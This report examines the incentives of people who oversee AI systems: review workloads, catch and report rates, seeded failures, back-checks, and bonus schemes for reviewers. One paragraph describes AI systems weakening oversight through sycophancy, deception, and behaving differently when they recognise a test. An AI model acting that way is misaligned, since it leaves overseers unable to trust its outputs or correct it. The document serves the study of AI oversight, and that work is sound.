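# Incentives for the People Who Oversee AI Systems: Pay, Local Ties, Rotation, Peer Pressure and Collusion

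## Who oversees AI systems and where their incentives fail

People who oversee AI look for failures in AI systems or in the safety practices of the companies that develop them. Some read a system's output daily, while others test new models before release or audit their developers. Nearly all are employees or contractors, and their workloads, colleagues, contract renewals and career prospects can each affect how many failures they find and how many they report. Much of the thinking on this problem comes from the economics of organisations and from research on financial auditing, where people have long worried about overseers who depend on those they oversee.

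### Reviewers, safety staff and evaluators

Reviewers work for the organisation that runs an AI system and check its outputs or actions, as a software engineer does when reading AI-written code. In many companies, a colleague must approve a proposed code change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code base. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company for 28 months. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, so the company's engineers now mostly review AI-written code rather than each other's.

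A developer's own safety staff might test whether a new model is unusually good at hacking or biology, and the developer often publishes some of their results in a "system card" at release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, such results can lead a developer to make the model decline certain requests or to postpone the release. Safety staff who find a serious problem are therefore reporting something that could cost their own employer money.

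Evaluators come from outside organisations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's model Astra before its public release. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first arrangement for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's.

### A review desk with ten readers

An example with made-up figures shows how the incentives work. A company runs AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as processing refunds or changing customer records, and keeps a transcript of every run. Ten reviewers read 2,000 transcripts a week, 200 each. One transcript in 200 contains a serious failure, so there are ten a week. A reviewer who reads attentively notices 80% of the failures in her transcripts, and one who skims notices 30%. Reading attentively takes extra effort, and a reviewer would need $2 a transcript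 to make up for it.

The reviewers catch eight failures a week if they all read attentively and three if they all skim. The five extra catches cost 2,000 × $2 = $4,000 in effort, or $800 each, which is worthwhile if a missed failure costs the company $20,000. But the reviewers bear the $4,000 while the company gets the benefit. On a flat weekly wage, a reviewer who skims saves herself $400 worth of effort a week, and her 200 completed transcripts look just like an attentive colleague's.

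### The principal-agent problem, with a watcher in the middle

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal hands a job to an agent, which in this older sense of the word means anyone who acts on another's behalf. Their interests differ somewhere. A principal who saw everything could manage this by paying only for good work, but the principal cannot see enough to do so. Sometimes the agent's effort is hidden, as when a reviewer skims. Sometimes the agent has information that the principal lacks. For example, a reviewer who has noticed a failure can keep it from her employer if the news would embarrass a friend on the engineering team.

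Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this analysis to AI, with a person or company as the principal and the AI system as the agent. The usual remedies are monitoring and better-matched rewards and punishments, but both are difficult to apply to an AI system. To monitor the system, the principal needs some way to observe and understand what it is doing. To choose rewards and punishments, the principal must either work out what "motivates" the system or assume that it responds to incentives as a person would.

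So the principal has a human oversee the AI system. This helps, but it adds another principal-agent problem, because the overseer can also save effort or withhold information. When the overseer is an outside evaluator, the principal is usually a regulator or the public, and the evaluator is watching a company that can offer money and contracts. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business and a developer who hopes for a clean report both gain from a softened finding. The public relies on the report but cannot easily tell that it has been softened.

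### Access, noticing and reporting

For a failure to reach the principal, the overseer must have access to the material that contains it, must notice it, and must report it. The chance of all this is a product:

P(failure reaches principal) = P(access) × P(notices, given access) × P(reports, given that she noticed)

The middle term is the overseer's catch rate and the last is her report rate. Auditing researchers have used this pair for decades. In 1981, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions.

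Access needs its own term in AI because the developer often decides what an outsider may examine and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Even the most diligent evaluator cannot notice a failure that would surface only after access ends.

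Several fairly high rates can multiply to a low one. Suppose the company in the example keeps no transcripts for some of its agents, so only 70% of all failures reach the desk. The reviewers read attentively and catch 80% of those, and they report 90% of what they catch. Then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so about half of all failures are never reported to anyone who could act on them. Because the rates multiply, a low rate at one stage also limits what spending on another can achieve. If the whole desk reads attentively instead of skimming, it notices five more failures a week, but if reviewers report only one in five of the failures they notice, management hears of only one more.

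The choices open to someone who designs oversight act on different factors, and some of them help one factor at the expense of another.

| Decision | Factor | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure catch rates | Noticing | Makes the difference between reading and skimming visible |
| How to pay reviewers | Noticing | Can repay the cost of attention |
| Who hires and pays the evaluator | Reporting | Changes who can punish an unwelcome finding |
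| How close overseers sit to the developer | Access, reporting | Closeness opens doors and makes bad news harder to deliver |
| Terms of an evaluator's contract | Access, reporting | Fix what the evaluator may see and publish |
| When to rotate overseers | Noticing, reporting | Newcomers know the system less well and owe fewer favours |
| How many reviewers read a case | Noticing | Another reader may catch a miss, or each may rely on the other |
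| Safeguards against collusion | Reporting | Make a quiet deal riskier or less profitable |
| Limits on the AI system's influence | Noticing | Keep the system from steering its reader away from a failure |
| Protection for people who report | Reporting | Lowers the personal price of speaking up |

### Why AI is hard to watch

Serious failures are rare in any AI system that an organisation would keep running, and reviewers who expect to find nothing become less attentive because they have little reason to look hard. At the desk, a reviewer meets one serious failure a week on average. Even an attentive reviewer will find nothing in about 45% of weeks, compared with about 74% for one who skims. A manager can therefore learn very little from an empty week about how carefully someone reads.

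Volume makes this worse. The study by He and colleagues covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment dropped from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

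These review figures are descriptive trends from one company, not causal estimates, but they look more like the result of overload than of misplaced trust in AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review, and after the mandate they drew about 9% more human comments. Data from open-source AI projects tend to support the same explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the human review rate for AI-written pull requests is a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors produce it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based in part on interviews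 with 24 developers who carry heavy review loads, links the growing volume of reviews to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

With the same growth at the review desk, 3.1 times the transcripts and 1.5 times the staff, fifteen reviewers would have to read 6,200 transcripts a week. In a 40-hour week, each reviewer would have under six minutes per transcript, down from twelve. If the failure rate stayed the same, those transcripts would include 31 failures. If the time pressure led everyone to skim, the reviewers would miss about 22 of them a week, up from two when everyone read attentively.

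Missed failures often come to light late or not at all. When a reviewer wrongly passes a transcript, it is archived with the sound ones, and the mistake may go unnoticed unless a customer complains. The same problem arose in a study by He and colleagues, which used a far larger data set. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise as human review decreased, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But such reversals are a short-term signal and miss many defects, so the study could not rule out a decline in quality. Employers who want to reward good reviewing have the same problem when they decide what to pay.

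Unlike a set of accounts, an AI system can also respond to being overseen. Gabison and Xian list several behaviours, inherited from training, that weaken a principal's oversight. One is sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a human judge would like instead of the better one. Another is deception, or causing false beliefs, which widens the gap between what the system "knows" and what its overseer knows. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that the field is losing its ability to evaluate models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any goal far beyond the task itself.

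### Article 14 and institutionalised distrust

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties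 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU law already regulates.

Neither article regulates overseers' pay or their independence from the people they watch. "Support" might include enough time to read, though the text does not specify this. A company with ten well-trained reviewers who earn a flat wage and skim everything could probably make a decent case that it complies. Laux and Ruschemeier add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act splits responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the firms that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer sets their quota.

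The legal scholar Johann Laux took up the missing half of the problem while the Act was still a draft. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates overseers who lack competence from overseers with the wrong incentives, and argues that institutions should expect to have both. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can afford to trust a government, on this view, partly because its constitution assumes that officials may abuse their power and provides elections and courts against them. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

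- Justification: evidence that the oversight works should back any decision to rely on it.
- Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, since the hope of repeat commissions pulls them towards the developer's interests.
- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, in case one of them has bad motives.
- Limited competence of institutions: oversight bodies should check one another, so that none accumulates too much power.
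- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms should be able to appeal, and negligent overseers might face liability.
- Transparency: the public should be able to learn how oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux expects every principle that applies to a given kind of overseer to improve incentives. The effects on competence are less certain, and rotation may reduce competence because auditors need time to learn how to vet a system. Requiring two people to decide together, as in the biometric rule, may be enough to guard against one corrupt colleague. But two people are almost always too few to make a decision more accurate by pooling their judgements, so Laux would add a third if accuracy were the aim.

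All this is institutional theory, written mainly with public bodies in mind, and the expected effects come from Laux's reasoning, not from experiments. He says more research is needed on how outside incentives and inner motivation affect overseers' performance. Under his principle of justification, organisations would run such tests on their own overseers. A review desk would check how many of the week's ten failures its readers missed.

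## Measuring how many failures a reviewer catches

A manager can count the failures a reviewer reports but not the ones she misses, so her approvals, rejections and hours are not enough to calculate the share of failures she catches.

Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound transcripts. If she reads 200 transcripts a week and one contains a real failure, she flags on average 0.8 failures and four sound transcripts, or 4.8 in all. A colleague who reads nothing and flags one transcript in 42 at random will average almost exactly the same numbers of flags and approvals. If he leaves each transcript open for twelve minutes, his hours will match hers too, but he will catch only about 2.4% of failures.

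A very high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a careful user might approve about as many. Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out how many of them people would stop.

### The low-prevalence effect

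People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

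Professionals also tend to miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the later session. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but low motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients were involved.

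When targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to call an ambiguous case a target, and they stop searching sooner. Their attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) tested 60 people on rare and common targets and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

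A particular kind of target can be far rarer than targets overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these items each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the desk, one transcript in 200 contains a serious failure, but a given kind of failure, such as an agent sending one customer's records to another, might occur in one in 5,000.

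All these experiments used images, which people search in seconds. Reading a transcript takes minutes, and a failure may be something the agent should have done but did not. There is less evidence on text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements.

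Anthropic's experiment is closer to the desk's work. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. No group saw dangerous commands often, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue.

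Human review of text can work well where errors are common. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes drafted by speech recognition. This is consistent with rare errors being harder to catch in text too, though the tasks differ in other ways. Transcript readers probably do miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare (the low-prevalence effect), but the size of the effect is unknown, so a desk would have to measure its own catch rate.

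### Seeded failures

A seeded failure is a known failure placed among real cases, so the person running the test knows how many there were to find. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was fictitious, and the system records hits and misses. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

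A review desk could make seeds by changing the names, dates and amounts in failures it has already confirmed, or by adding a failure to a transcript that had none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests AI reviewers rather than people, plants one wrong figure in a short brief on company finances. The figure might come from an earlier period or another company, or have two digits swapped. Each of these is certainly wrong, which matters because a reviewer who passes a debatable seed may just disagree with whoever wrote it. For the same reason, Evans and colleagues used cancers that a biopsy had confirmed. They chose a range of tumour types and difficulty levels, and gave every case a fictitious name and identification number.

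The desk then adds the seeds to the queue at random times. If it uses 40 a week, four per reviewer, and each takes twelve minutes to read, the desk spends eight hours a week reading them. The queue should also include some transcripts that someone has edited without introducing a failure, like the 50 normal mammograms in the hospital study. Otherwise, reviewers could learn to flag anything that looks edited.

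A reviewer scores a hit by flagging the seed and pointing to the right step in the transcript. This measures noticing and reporting together, since a reviewer who noticed a seed and kept quiet would score a miss. But a reviewer who cannot tell seeds from real failures has little reason to hide only the seeds. Seeds that embarrass nobody will not reveal whether she would keep quiet about a real failure to spare a friend on the engineering team.

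Finally, the desk must withdraw every seed before anyone acts on it. A coordinator outside the desk keeps a list of the seeds. When a reviewer flags one, the software displays a notice that it was a seed and stops her report before it reaches the engineers. The coordinator removes missed seeds from the archive so that nobody later contacts a fictitious customer or counts a seed as a real failure.

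Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. With 40 seeds a week, the desk's queue contains 50 failures instead of ten, or about 2.5% of transcripts instead of 0.5%. Seeing failures more often probably makes reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered 50 seeds among 250 real searches and found that students detected more of the real targets. A further experiment suggested that the gain came from targets seeming more common, not from feedback alone. But when students looked for two kinds of target and the seeds were all of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. A desk that seeds only mistaken refunds could therefore record a rising catch rate while its reviewers get no better at catching leaked customer data.

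### How many seeds it takes

After four weeks, each reviewer has read 16 seeds. An attentive reviewer who catches 80% of seeds will catch about 13 of them on average, and a skimmer who catches 30% will catch about five. If the manager sets the pass mark at nine, the attentive reviewer fails less than 1% of the time and the skimmer passes less than 3% of the time. A month is therefore enough to spot someone who has largely stopped reading. Still, ten attentive reviewers would produce about one failing score a year by chance, so a manager should take a second look before acting on a failing score.

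Smaller differences take much longer to detect. The number of seeds needed for each of two reviewers is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true catch rates. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of declaring a difference between equally good reviewers, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For 80% against 70%:

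n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

At four seeds a week, 290 seeds take about 73 weeks, or nearly 17 months. Distinguishing 80% from 30% would take only 12 seeds per reviewer, because the gap is five times as wide and the number of seeds needed falls with the square of the gap. The desk could speed up the harder comparison by giving each reviewer 73 seeds a week, but then more than a quarter of what she read would be fake.

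The whole desk reads 290 seeds in just over seven weeks. By comparing two such periods, a manager could detect a fall in the average catch rate from 80% to 70%, provided the seeds were equally hard in both. Monthly rankings of individual reviewers would mostly reflect luck, which matters even more if the desk pays bonuses for catching seeds.

### Back-checks

A back-check is a second, independent examination of cases already reviewed. Survey researchers use back-checks to find out whether interviewers conducted their interviews, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, also used them. *Data quality checks*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, recommends back-checking at least 10% of respondents and at least one respondent per interviewer, with a separate team where possible. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit,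 advises back-checking within three days and more intensively in the first few weeks.

The desk would draw its sample at random from both flagged and approved transcripts after the first review, so that nobody knows in advance which ones a colleague will reread. The back-checker sees neither the first reviewer's name nor her verdict, because someone who knows that a colleague approved a transcript has a reason to expect no failures in it. If the two disagree, a third person decides without knowing who gave which verdict, and records the reason. J-PAL warns that a discrepancy can be hard to interpret. At the desk, the first reviewer might not have read the transcript, might have misunderstood it, or might have applied an ambiguous rule differently, and only the first is a failure of effort.

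Back-checks test reviewers on real failures, but they produce results slowly. A 10% sample is 200 transcripts a week, which is a full-time job for one person, and it contains only one serious failure on average. If the first reviewers read attentively and miss a fifth of serious failures, a back-checker who catches 80% will find an overlooked one about every six weeks, compared with about every two weeks if they all skim. A manager can find problems faster by also checking unusually quick reviews, but should keep these out of the random sample, because only that sample represents the whole desk's work.

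### Recognisable seeds and shared blind spots

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected-threat images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, in 24%, and unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 26%. Some images had both problems. A desk can test its own seeds by mixing them with real past failures and asking reviewers to pick out the fakes. If the reviewers do better than chance, the seeds need improving. A reviewer who often flags the harmless edited transcripts is another warning sign.

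Seeds can also look real and still be too easy. The hit rate on projected threats was 88%, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different tests, so the gap does not prove that projected threats are easier, but a desk should look for a similar gap in its own data. When a customer complaint or a back-check reveals a real failure, the desk can look up whether the first reviewer flagged it. If reviewers catch 85% of seeds but flagged only half of these failures, the seeds are probably too easy. Failures that surface through complaints are a skewed sample, though, because someone has often missed them already. Recording how often reviewers miss each seed helps keep the difficulty steady from month to month.

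Back-checks have a different weakness. They estimate the first reviewer's catch rate accurately only if she and the back-checker make their mistakes independently. The estimate is the share of the real failures found by the back-checker that the first reviewer had also flagged. Suppose the back-checked transcripts contain 100 real failures. If each person independently catches 80%, the back-checker finds 80 and the first reviewer had flagged 64 of those, which gives the correct 80%. If both miss the same 20 failures and catch the rest, the first reviewer had flagged all 80 that the back-checker finds, so her catch rate appears to be 100%.

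Such overlap is likely when people have the same training and expectations. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed how students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If reviewers and back-checkers almost always agree, but customers keep reporting failures that both passed, this suggests that they share a blind spot. Back-checkers with a different background, or seeds written by someone outside the desk, may expose it.

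### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who flags every transcript catches every seed, so the desk also needs each reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of sound transcripts she flags. The third and fourth rows of this table show what would happen if the desk scored only catches. The false-alarm rates are made up, like the rest of the example.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 200 transcripts | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
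|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads attentively | 80% | 2% | 4.8 | 78 points |
| Skims | 30% | 1% | 2.3 | 29 points |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 200 | 0 points |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 50% | 100 | 0 points |

The false-alarm rate also helps explain why a catch rate has risen. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where a third of the images were test items with known answers. When cancerous cells made up 50% of the test items instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers among the other images but raised more false alarms, even though those images contained the same share of cancers. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms when they added seeds. A desk that adds seeds should track both rates to see whether its reviewers are reading better or just flagging more.

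Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate treats a point of each as equally important, which may not suit the desk. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point catches one extra failure per reviewer every 100 weeks, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point gives someone two more sound transcripts to recheck every week. If a missed failure costs $20,000, the two changes matter equally only when a recheck costs about $100. If rechecks cost less, the desk should tolerate more false alarms, but it should still require reviewers to mark the step where the failure occurred, because someone who flags everything without reading will rarely mark the right step.

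## Paying for attention when failures are rare

A desk that can measure catch rates can also pay reviewers based on them. The simplest scheme pays a reviewer whenever a transcript turns out to have been handled correctly. This becomes extremely expensive when the AI rarely fails, because a reviewer who does nothing gets paid almost as often as one who reads every line.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

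Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025 as the human-AI contracting paradox. They assume that attention takes a worker effort, that her employer cannot see that effort, and that she does whatever leaves her best off. As AI errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep her attentive rises steeply. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer may then rationally delay adopting better AI, run it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. This can happen even when a good system with attentive people would produce the best results.

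The review desk shows where the cost comes from. Suppose the company pays a reviewer an amount B for every transcript that ends without a missed failure, and ignore false alarms for now. If p is the share of transcripts with a failure and q is her catch rate, she earns B with probability 1 − p(1 − q). Reading attentively instead of skimming raises that probability by p × (q_read − q_skim), so it is worth the effort cost c only if:

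B × p × (q_read − q_skim) ≥ c

With one failure in 200 transcripts, catch rates of 80% for attentive reading and 30% for inattentive reading, and an effort cost of $2, B must be at least 2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5) = $800 per transcript. If the AI improves to one failure in 2,000, B must be at least $8,000. The company pays B on nearly every transcript, so even at $800 its weekly bill is about $1.6 million. Attentive reading catches five more failures a week, which are worth $100,000 at $20,000 each, so paying for correct outcomes costs about 16 times what the attention is worth.

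The payment must be even larger if the company never discovers some of the missed failures. If it discovers only one in five, a skimmer usually gets paid despite her misses, and B rises from $800 to $4,000.

Fines would be much cheaper. An $800 fine for each missed failure would give a reviewer the same incentive to read, and an attentive reviewer would expect to lose only 80 cents per transcript. But few employers could collect such fines, and careful reviewers who were unlucky would also have to pay them. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) rule out fines by assuming that pay never falls below zero. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, but a reviewer can lose no more than the job is worth to them.

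Without fines, most of the $800 is what economists call a rent, or pay beyond what compensates for the effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, which raises the rent her employer must pay to keep her from shirking.

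### A bonus for each proven catch

The company could instead pay only when a reviewer flags a failure and someone confirms that it is real. Reading attentively raises her chance of earning this bonus by the same p × (q_read − q_skim), so the bonus must also be $800. But she earns it on very few transcripts, so the expected cost is $800 × 0.005 × 0.8 = $3.20 per transcript. If only one transcript in 2,000 contains a failure, the bonus must be $8,000, but she earns it a tenth as often, so the expected cost is still $3.20.

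A reviewer who reads 200 transcripts a week expects $640 a week in bonuses in both cases. When one transcript in 200 contains a failure, she earns at least one bonus in just over half of all weeks. When one in 2,000 does, she earns an $8,000 bonus once every 12 or 13 weeks on average, and more than a third of quarters pass without any bonus. The standard deviation of her weekly bonus income rises from about $710 to about $2,260. Most people would want higher average pay to accept that much risk, so the cost does rise somewhat as failures become rarer.

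This scheme also depends on establishing whether each flagged transcript contains a serious failure. That is easier than finding the failures a reviewer missed, but the manager who must confirm an $8,000 catch has a reason to decide that it was not serious. Where a failure is a matter of judgement, such as a misleading answer to a customer, the reviewer and the manager may never agree.

### A bonus for each seeded failure

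Yin and his co-authors prove that more sophisticated ways of paying for accuracy do not solve the problem. If a worker's pay rises in proportion to the number of her correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p as failures become rarer. Under any rule based on which results were correct, the expected payment still grows without limit, though possibly more slowly. For a worker who does not mind risk, it must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p).

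The proof covers bonuses for high average accuracy, pay for agreeing with other workers, and random spot checks. Spot checks fail because the AI is right in almost every case checked, so a worker who accepts everything passes nearly every check. A bonus for each proven catch avoids this result because it also depends on whether the AI was wrong.

The proposed remedy is to make the AI wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks. With probability ρ, the employer gives the worker an incorrect AI output whose correct answer it already knows, and pays her a bonus b if she corrects it. She has to choose her effort e before she knows which tasks are planted. She therefore increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

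ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is how much she values the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her catch rate, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort. The AI's failure rate does not appear, so the same bonus keeps her equally attentive no matter how good the AI becomes.

The review desk can use its seeded failures, about 2% of transcripts, in this way. A bonus of $200 per seed caught makes attentive reading worth an extra $200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = $2 per transcript, which just covers the effort. The bonus has an expected cost of $200 × 0.02 × 0.8 = $3.20 per transcript, regardless of the AI's error rate.

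| What the company pays for | Payment at 1 failure in 200 | Payment at 1 in 2,000 | Expected cost per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed failure | $800 | $8,000 | About $799, rising to about $7,999 |
| Each proven catch | $800 | $8,000 | $3.20 at both rates |
| Each seeded failure caught | $200 | $200 | $3.20 at both rates |

An attentive reviewer catches an average of 3.2 of her four weekly seeds and earns $640. A skimmer catches 1.2 and earns $240, and the $400 difference matches the value of the effort that skimming saves. The standard deviation of an attentive reviewer's weekly bonus is $160, far less than it would be with a bonus for real catches.

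With seeding, the bonuses cost the desk a steady $6,400 a week, but attentive reading saves less as the AI improves. It saves $100,000 a week when the failure rate is one in 200 and $10,000 when it is one in 2,000. Below about one in 3,100, the bonuses cost more than they save, unless the reviewers accept a lower base wage in return. If they don't, the desk would do better to read fewer transcripts and choose the riskier ones.

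A single monthly bonus for catching at least nine of 16 seeds looks cheaper than a bonus for each seed, but it lets a reviewer gain by skimming some of her transcripts. About $1,650 would repay her for reading everything attentively instead of skimming everything. If she read three-quarters of her transcripts attentively and skimmed the rest, however, she would still pass about 89% of the time, compared with over 99% if she read everything attentively. She would lose about $170 in expected bonus and save effort she values at $400. A bonus for each seed avoids this problem because the twelfth catch pays as much as the ninth.

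Yin and his co-authors tested their method by simulation, using survey and protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives with a budget about 80% smaller on the survey data and about 70% smaller on the protein data. But the simulated workers all followed the model's formula for effort, so these results do not show how real people would respond to the bonuses.

### Experiments on pay and AI advice

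Experiments with people suggest that pay can change how much they rely on AI, but it improves their accuracy less reliably. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a rational person follows AI advice whenever:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, P_H is the chance that the person is right, λ is the effort of thinking, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Because thinking takes effort, the person sometimes follows the AI even when she would be more accurate on her own.

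In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group of 60 earned a flat reward for correct answers. A second group got a smaller reward plus a bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

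| Pay per correct answer | AI answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images where people beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p if solved alone and the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The fall in reliance is large and convincing, but the accuracy gains are less so. Holstein and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.04 for the third group's overall gain. A t-statistic measures how clearly a difference stands out from chance, and the usual threshold is about 2. With 60 people per group, an effect of the size they report would normally give about 0.5. Their weighting method may have overstated the certainty. The gain on images where people beat the AI is larger, but by the same calculation it is also below the threshold.

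Some people in the second group chose to solve a task and then copied the AI's answer to collect the bonus. People in this group chose to solve a task and gave the same answer as the AI 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the flat-reward group. Copying doesn't explain all of this increase, because people who solve more of the tasks that the AI gets right will also match it more often. But several participants admitted to chasing the bonus. A desk that paid for effort, such as opening every file in a transcript, would probably see the same behaviour.

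In another experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered people checking facts a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached 80% accuracy. Among those without AI help, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus did not help people with AI assistance either, but unassisted people who could earn it did better on the items that the AI got wrong. The target was far above average accuracy, so many people may have thought they couldn't reach it.

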